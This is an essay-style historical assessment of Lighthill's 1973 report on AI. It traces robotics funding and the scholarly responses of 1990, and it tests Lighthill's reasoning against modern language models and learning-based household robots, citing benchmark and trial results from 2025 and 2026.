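American funding for robots continued after 1973. In October of that year, eight months after Edinburgh lost its support, the defence research agency ARPA was sponsoring the Stanford work that Bolles and Paul (1973) described in *The Use of Sensory Feedback in a Programmable Assembly System*. By 1976 a National Science Foundation programme named Research Applied to National Needs was sponsoring Stanford's assembly work (Binford, Grossman and Liu, 1976). The change of sponsor suggests that practical purposes were becoming more important, as Lighthill had recommended. But Congress had told the defence department to concentrate on military needs, so the robots' failures may not have been the reason for the change.

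The Japanese government's factory assembly programme also belonged to category A. Honda is the clearest exception to Lighthill's second claim, because it had been funding research on walking robots since 1986 with no prospect of an early product.

The second claim was at best half right. Category B did lose prestige and money in Britain, but an official decision caused this before the slow decline Lighthill had described could happen. In the United States and Japan, sponsors seem to have moved towards practical robots without giving up on robotics. Nobody in the exchanges of 1990 produced annual totals for category B, so the size of any fall is unknown.

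### Did the forecast fulfil itself?

Lighthill wrote for the body that funded British AI, and he wanted to influence it. In an interview published in February 1986, which Michie quotes, he described his aim as "damping down the enthusiasm" for progress through cooperation between biologists and computer scientists. He wanted to free both groups for the work he thought each needed to do.

Lam argued that the forecast could not have been self-fulfilling, because so much AI research was going on outside Britain. But he thought the report had an outsized effect within Britain, particularly on the many people who had never read it. He had served on a government research board, and he compared such committees to juries that have no view until one member expresses a strong opinion. Michie replied that Britain had been doing a substantial share of the world's best AI research in 1973, and that harm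 to British researchers mattered even if research continued in other countries. McCarthy supposed that the report had done little harm "except to the British competitive position".

The *Knowledge Engineering Review* published Lam's article, comments on it and his reply (Sparck Jones and Lam, *Comments on Martin Lam's article*). In the reply, Lam conceded that nobody could test whether AI would have thrived without Lighthill. He then turned to the United States, where there had been no such report. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in July 1990 that American AI companies were cutting back. Five years earlier, some market researchers had predicted annual sales of $4 billion by 1990, but the latest estimates were no more than hundreds of millions.

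Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, thought critics had overlooked how few people worked on AI. Her university had about twenty-five times as many graduate students in biology as in AI. She was surprised that AI had progressed as much as it had. The small number of researchers is another possible explanation for slow progress in every country, one that doesn't depend on Lighthill's reasons or his influence.

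The comparison with other countries is strong evidence that Lighthill's report did not make its own first claim come true. American and Japanese researchers kept their laboratories and still had no general-purpose robot in 1997. The report could be the reason only if a few British groups would otherwise have achieved what everyone else together could not. But in Britain his second claim, that funding would fall, helped cause the fall, so he deserves no credit for predicting it there.

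### Where the useful robots went

Practical robots did move into industry. The engineer Victor Scheinman designed robot arms in an AI laboratory at Stanford, then developed them into the PUMA, a factory arm that Unimation built for General Motors. In 1980 he helped found Automatix, the first company to market industrial robots with built-in vision. Edinburgh replaced Freddy with a PUMA the same year, so by then a factory product could serve a research group better than the robot it had built itself.

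Some work on language and problem solving moved towards psychology, as Lighthill had also predicted. Michie traces the later cognitive science groups at Edinburgh and Sussex partly to Longuet-Higgins's research unit. Lam thought Lighthill was right to credit Winograd's block-stacking program to the study of language, because he saw no evidence that robotics had been able to use it. Neural networks moved in the opposite direction, beginning as models of the brain and becoming commercial software.

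The third claim was thus broadly right, but Lighthill had defined category B so that a robot no longer belonged to it once it became useful. P2 and Cog still had no use in 1997, so they remained in the category.

### Did AI split?

Lighthill was most confident that AI would break apart, and this was his worst prediction. In 1974, a year after his report appeared, Edinburgh set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Michie, in Wheeler and Michie, credits it with the world's first undergraduate courses in the subject. Edinburgh did lose its leading researchers on the mind, Gregory in 1970 and Longuet-Higgins in 1974, but Lighthill's theory doesn't explain their departures very well. Bushell describes internal conflicts so serious that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to a separate department.

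Lam judged Lighthill more right than wrong, but faulted him for refusing to treat AI as one field worth an "integral research effort". Lam thought that by 1990 researchers defined AI as much by their techniques as by their subject, and that its branches had a family resemblance. He wasn't entirely sure, and wondered whether redefining the field had settled the matter.

Michie was sure that later history had not borne out the prediction, and pointed to the new research centres that were combining computing with psychology. His best argument was about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. Many engineers tried to build them by asking specialists for their rules. Psychologists already knew that people often cannot describe a skill that has become automatic with practice. A good typist, for example, can type the alphabet in a few seconds but takes several minutes to label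 the keys on a diagram of the keyboard. Michie said that the companies making money used programs that worked out the rules from records of specialists' decisions. One such system, for Siemens, had more than 30,000 rules.

This is a good reason for automation engineers to talk to psychologists, and so for a bridge between categories A and C. It isn't evidence that general robots had succeeded, and Michie did not say they had. His verdict and Lam's conflict less than they seem, because Michie was defending the unity of AI, and Lam also thought Lighthill was wrong about that.

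McCarthy agreed with Michie that AI had survived, but for a different reason. He thought it had developed as a branch of applied mathematics and computer science, and that even the learning methods of neural networks came from mathematics rather than from observations of the brain. If he was right, AI had held together without much of a bridge to biology, which undermines Lighthill's assumption that only category B could unite the field and makes Michie's bridge look less essential.

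Lighthill was right that AI would become more specialised. By 1997 robotics, computer vision and language processing had their own conferences and journals. Wheeler, writing in 2001, saw language research merging into cognitive science, expert systems into computer science and planning into military applications. Universities were closing separate AI departments and folding them into larger schools of informatics. Yet Wheeler thought that AI had become more distinct as a discipline over the previous ten years. Specialists had moved closer to their applications, as Lighthill expected, but the "fission" he predicted had not happened.

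### The end of the century and the rival forecasts

Extending the deadline to the end of 2000 makes little difference. Sony began selling Aibo, a robot dog, in 1999, and Honda introduced ASIMO, a smaller successor to P2, in late 2000. Neither was a general-purpose robot, but both count slightly against the second and third claims, because large companies were spending money on machines that imitated animals or people and did no useful work.

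Researchers also began holding robot football tournaments in August 1997, a month after the deadline. In 2001 Michie described programming Sony's dogs to play as "backbreaking". He thought the leading teams had still not made robots as teachable as Freddy was becoming in the 1970s. He was biased, but this view is striking from one of Lighthill's chief opponents.

Conversational programs had not done much better. In 1950 Turing had predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a program from a person after a five-minute typed conversation. Michie showed that this standard was lenient, because a program could meet it even if 40 per cent of questioners saw through it and the rest guessed. Half of the guesses would be right, bringing the total to exactly 70 per cent. He still judged the programs of 2001 "superficial and incoherent".

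The scientists who wrote to Lighthill in 1972 had been far more wrong than he was. No all-purpose intelligence with a human-sized store of knowledge appeared in the 1980s, and no machine intelligence exceeded the human level by 2000. However, the scientists described these as possibilities in the phrases Lighthill quoted, and he had good reason to pick the boldest letters. His published critics were harder to prove wrong because they gave no dates for a general-purpose robot. Even in 1990, McCarthy said only that matching human performance in every domain might take "between 5 years and 500 years". Anyone who had assumed in 1972 that robots would go on improving slowly would also have got the first claim right, though several respected scientists evidently did not assume this.

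## What later robots and general-purpose AI show about his reasoning

Lighthill declined to speculate beyond the end of the twentieth century, so later machines can test his reasoning but not the forecast itself. He based the forecast mainly on his belief that programs succeed only when people supply them with detailed knowledge of one subject at a time. The large neural networks of the 2020s are the best test of that belief so far.

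### Abilities that nobody programmed

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a language model, the calculation starts from a piece of text and ends with a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training then repeats four steps.

1. The computer runs the network on a passage of real text.
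2. It compares the prediction with the word that actually came next. The usual measure of error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to that word. The error is 4.6 if $p$ was 1 in 100, and 0.7 if it was 1 in 2.
3. It works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have reduced the error.
4. It moves all the weights a little in the helpful direction.

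These steps involve no politics or chemistry, but a lot of text is about those subjects, and whatever helps to predict that text reduces the error. In Winograd's example, councilmen refused a permit because "they feared violence". A network will predict the rest of the story better if its weights somehow capture who was likely to fear violence. No programmer has to write that rule, or even notice that the network needs it.

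In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) dates the breakthrough to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion weights, learned from 300 billion tokens, and could translate between languages and answer trivia questions without being trained specifically for either task. Lighthill had thought the prospects for translation programs versatile enough to sell were poor because they would need detailed stored knowledge.

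This kind of learning also avoids the combinatorial explosion. If each of GPT-3's weights could take only two values, there would be $2^{175,000,000,000}$ combinations, but training never searches through them. Instead, it uses calculus to find the helpful direction for every weight at once, which takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The total is about $6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11})$, or $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Doubling the number of weights would square the number of combinations but only double the number of operations. Faster computers therefore help a great deal, which Lighthill thought the explosion would prevent. No theorem guaranteed that small adjustments would lead to good weights in a network this size. Researchers found out by training one, which nobody could have done in 1972.

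By late 2026 general-purpose models had gone much further. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. In October 2026 OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, all by one unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

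These models still fail at most of the freelance projects, and OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten of the mathematics problems. But Lighthill claimed that general methods don't work, and he used theorem proving as an example of how the combinatorial explosion makes them fail.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Lighthill was right that capable programs would need an enormous amount of knowledge and that it would come from people. He defined a heuristic program as one that uses "a large amount of knowledge derived from human experience". That describes a language model rather well, since people wrote nearly all the text that GPT-3 learned from.

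Lighthill was wrong about how programs would acquire knowledge. DENDRAL, his best example of success, needed chemists and programmers to work through the chemistry of mass spectra together. GPT-3 learned through a single training procedure from text that people had mostly written for each other. This removes the need to prepare a program separately for each subject, which had made generality look hopeless.

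His view that the intelligence in such programs is really human also looks weaker than it did. It fit a chess program whose author had written the scoring rules, but it fits the mathematics results less well. The model learned its mathematics from people, as mathematicians do, but nobody had solved those problems before, so nobody could have supplied the answers.

John McCarthy, Lighthill's main opponent, did not foresee this route either. In 1990 he thought many of the remaining problems involved expressing common-sense knowledge in mathematical logic. He saw an important recent advance in the formal treatment of reasoning in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Language models acquired a good deal of common sense without any such formal system.

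### From pictures to movements

A vision-language-action model applies the same kind of training to robots. Lee explains how the first one, Google's 2023 model RT-2, worked. Google started with a network that had already learned from text and images, then trained it further to produce robot commands. In one test, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The network received this instruction with a picture from the robot's camera and output a string of numbers. Three set the position of the gripper, three set its angle and one set how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took another picture, and the cycle repeated. A task like this could take dozens of cycles.

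The robot correctly took the can to the photograph of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in its robot training. The network had learned who she was from the internet. It had learned to move objects from Google's staff, who had steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks in three test kitchens over 17 months.

Several of Google's robotics staff left to found the company Physical Intelligence. Ai, Amin and colleagues describe one of its later models, which has about five billion weights, in *π0.7*. The model uses the current view and the last few seconds from up to four cameras, along with the positions of the robot's joints. It produces 50 small movements at a time, about a second's worth on most of the company's robots, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the model produces a new set. A second network breaks a long job into short instructions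 such as "open the fridge door". A third generates an image of how the scene should look after the robot follows the instruction.

The company also trained π0.7 on poor performances, including failures by its earlier models. People scored each recording from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes, and operators now always ask the robot for a 5 with no mistakes. Adding lower-quality recordings of laundry folding improved the results when they had these labels, but could make the results worse when they didn't. People still put a lot of work into such a robot, but they demonstrate tasks and grade recordings instead of writing rules.

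### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The largest test of household robots in 2026 took place in 30 homes that the Californian company Figure rented around San Francisco Bay. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese news report, gives the rules. Figure's humanoid robot had to tidy away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold towels and put them in a basket. It had never been in these homes or handled these objects. Partly finished jobs earned no credit, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure.

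The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). It was also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes demonstration videos in which it tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees a substantial gap between this performance and dependable housework.

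Figure's comparison model bears most directly on Lighthill's premise. It had the same design and the same training in the three chores as the main model, but without first learning from Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour, it succeeded only 9 per cent of the time. No single test chore made up more than 1.9 per cent of that collection, so most of the improvement probably came from broad experience rather than detailed knowledge of any one chore. However, Figure ran the test itself, and because it had taught the robot all three chores in other places, the test shows that the robot could cope with new homes but not that it could learn a new job.

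Ai and colleagues tested their robots on new jobs. The robots could do some short ones, such as scooping rice into a cooker, without being trained on them specifically. Longer ones were too hard. For example, a robot could not cook a sweet potato when simply asked to, and a person had to talk it through opening the air fryer, picking up the potato and so on. The researchers then used these spoken instructions to train a network to take the person's place, and the robot did about as well.

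π0.7 also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had never been used for laundry, succeeding 80 per cent of the time. Ten expert operators, also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, managed 80.6 per cent by remote control. The result is impressive, but a person folding the shirt by hand would have been a much harder standard to match.

Results can look quite different when another group does the testing. *LM-X* (2026) compares three models on seven tasks, using four types of robot that were rare or absent in the early training of the group's own model. All three models received the same extra training for each task. The group's model succeeded in 73.5 per cent of trials, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in 50.7 per cent, and Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 in 36.4 per cent. The group had an obvious interest in the outcome, as do companies that test their own robots.

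The broadest independent review is *Where Autonomy Works*, by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. They found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people at the tasks in the review. The examples below come from this review, which they published in February, before Figure's test.

| Task | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods or unloading boxes in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human or faster |
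| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed |
| Sorting parcels for an hour | About 95% | About 4 times slower |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | About 5 times slower |
| Folding jeans and other difficult clothes | 75% | At least 10 times slower for jeans |
| A set of difficult tasks, including unlocking a door | About 52% on average | About 5 times slower with the key |

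The reliable robots in this table do simple, repetitive work, often in places people have arranged to suit them. Robots that deliver food or inspect underwater pipes are also in commercial use, because small position errors rarely matter in these jobs. No robot could assemble flat-pack furniture. In the best demonstration, a person had to drive the screws. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without retraining.

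Even the companies that build general models still adapt them to each job, which gives some support to Lighthill's preference for specialised work. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service for adapting its models with customers' own data. But the general model reduces the amount of data customers need, so generality now makes specialised robots easier to build, whereas Lighthill treated it as a distraction from building them.

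### Why language came first

Computers became good at conversation and reasoning well before robots became good with their hands. Lighthill had noticed an early version of this difference when he compared Winograd's program with the eye-hand machines, and it is still visible within single models. *Beyond Which* (2026) reports tests in which a robot picked out the right block from among others 90 per cent of the time but succeeded at an insertion task only 55 per cent of the time. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that Google DeepMind's new model could control an entire humanoid but still lagged in dexterity. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents the successor released in November as more dexterous and more reliable.

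One likely reason is a shortage of training data. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 15 million hours to read as much text as GPT-3 learned from. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of robot movements, which is a lot for robotics but less than a hundredth of that reading time. The model beat the previous best result on a test of simulated kitchen tasks by 10.8 percentage points but still failed 43 per cent of the time. The robotics company Figure hopes to close the gap by recording people. It says it is collecting 35 minutes of human activity every second, a rate that would produce 100,000 hours in about two days.

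Handling objects also requires more precision than moving around or using language. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Small failures also add up. A robot that gets each stage of a five-stage chore right 90 per cent of the time will finish the whole chore only 59 per cent of the time, unless it can notice a mistake and try again.

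Lighthill was right that eye-hand work was the harder problem, but he expected general conversation to be out of reach too. He wrote that the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose attempts to extend Winograd's methods to a much wider world. That may well be true of Winograd's methods, but researchers achieved general conversation with different ones. Language models also learned to converse without any physical experience of the world, which answers the question Michie had hoped to investigate with Freddy.

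Language later helped robots with unfamiliar tasks. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues reported the first robot controlled entirely by a learned system that could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. When Physical Intelligence retrained the model without text and images from the web, the robot still followed instructions 86 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of task, but its rate on unfamiliar ones fell from 94 to 80 per cent. Robot experience mattered even more, as leaving out data from stationary robots in many other homes cut the rate on unfamiliar tasks to 33 per cent.

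A vision-language-action model needs all the main skills that Lighthill grouped in category B, from eye-hand coordination to common-sense problem solving, and these skills seem to reinforce one another. This gives some support to the people who studied them together, although the method that combined them drew little from their programs.

### Neural networks as a bridge

Lighthill thought that robot building was failing as a bridge between automation (A) and brain research (C). Neural networks look like a better bridge. Lighthill knew them as models of the brain, and they now control robots and write software.

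At least one idea crossed from biology to engineering. In 1980 the Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima designed a pattern-recognition network based on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discoveries about the visual cortex. Yann LeCun and colleagues in the United States later trained networks with a similar layout to read handwriting, and banks began using them on cheques in the 1990s. Lighthill had listed Hubel among the people whose work or comments helped him, and had described recognising handwritten characters as "completely out of reach".

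McCarthy objected in 1990 that the learning methods of neural networks came from mathematics and not from the brain, and this is still largely true. The training steps described above come from calculus, and neuroscientists have not established that the brain does anything equivalent. Engineers working on machine translation developed the type of network used in today's language models, and it resembles the brain even less than Fukushima's did.

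AI has contributed more to brain research than it has taken from it. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared object-recognition networks with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting how the neurons would respond, although nobody had designed them to do so. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that the language models that were best at predicting the next word also tended to be best at predicting brain activity in people reading or listening to sentences.

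Researchers disagree about what this means. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that a network can predict brain activity well while working quite differently from a brain, and that networks for vision fail to reproduce many findings from experiments on human sight. Some networks, for example, rely on texture where people rely on shape. Lighthill had much the same worry in 1972. He thought network models could help explain the brain, but only if their builders avoided the applied mathematician's habit of "taking insufficient trouble to master the experimental facts".
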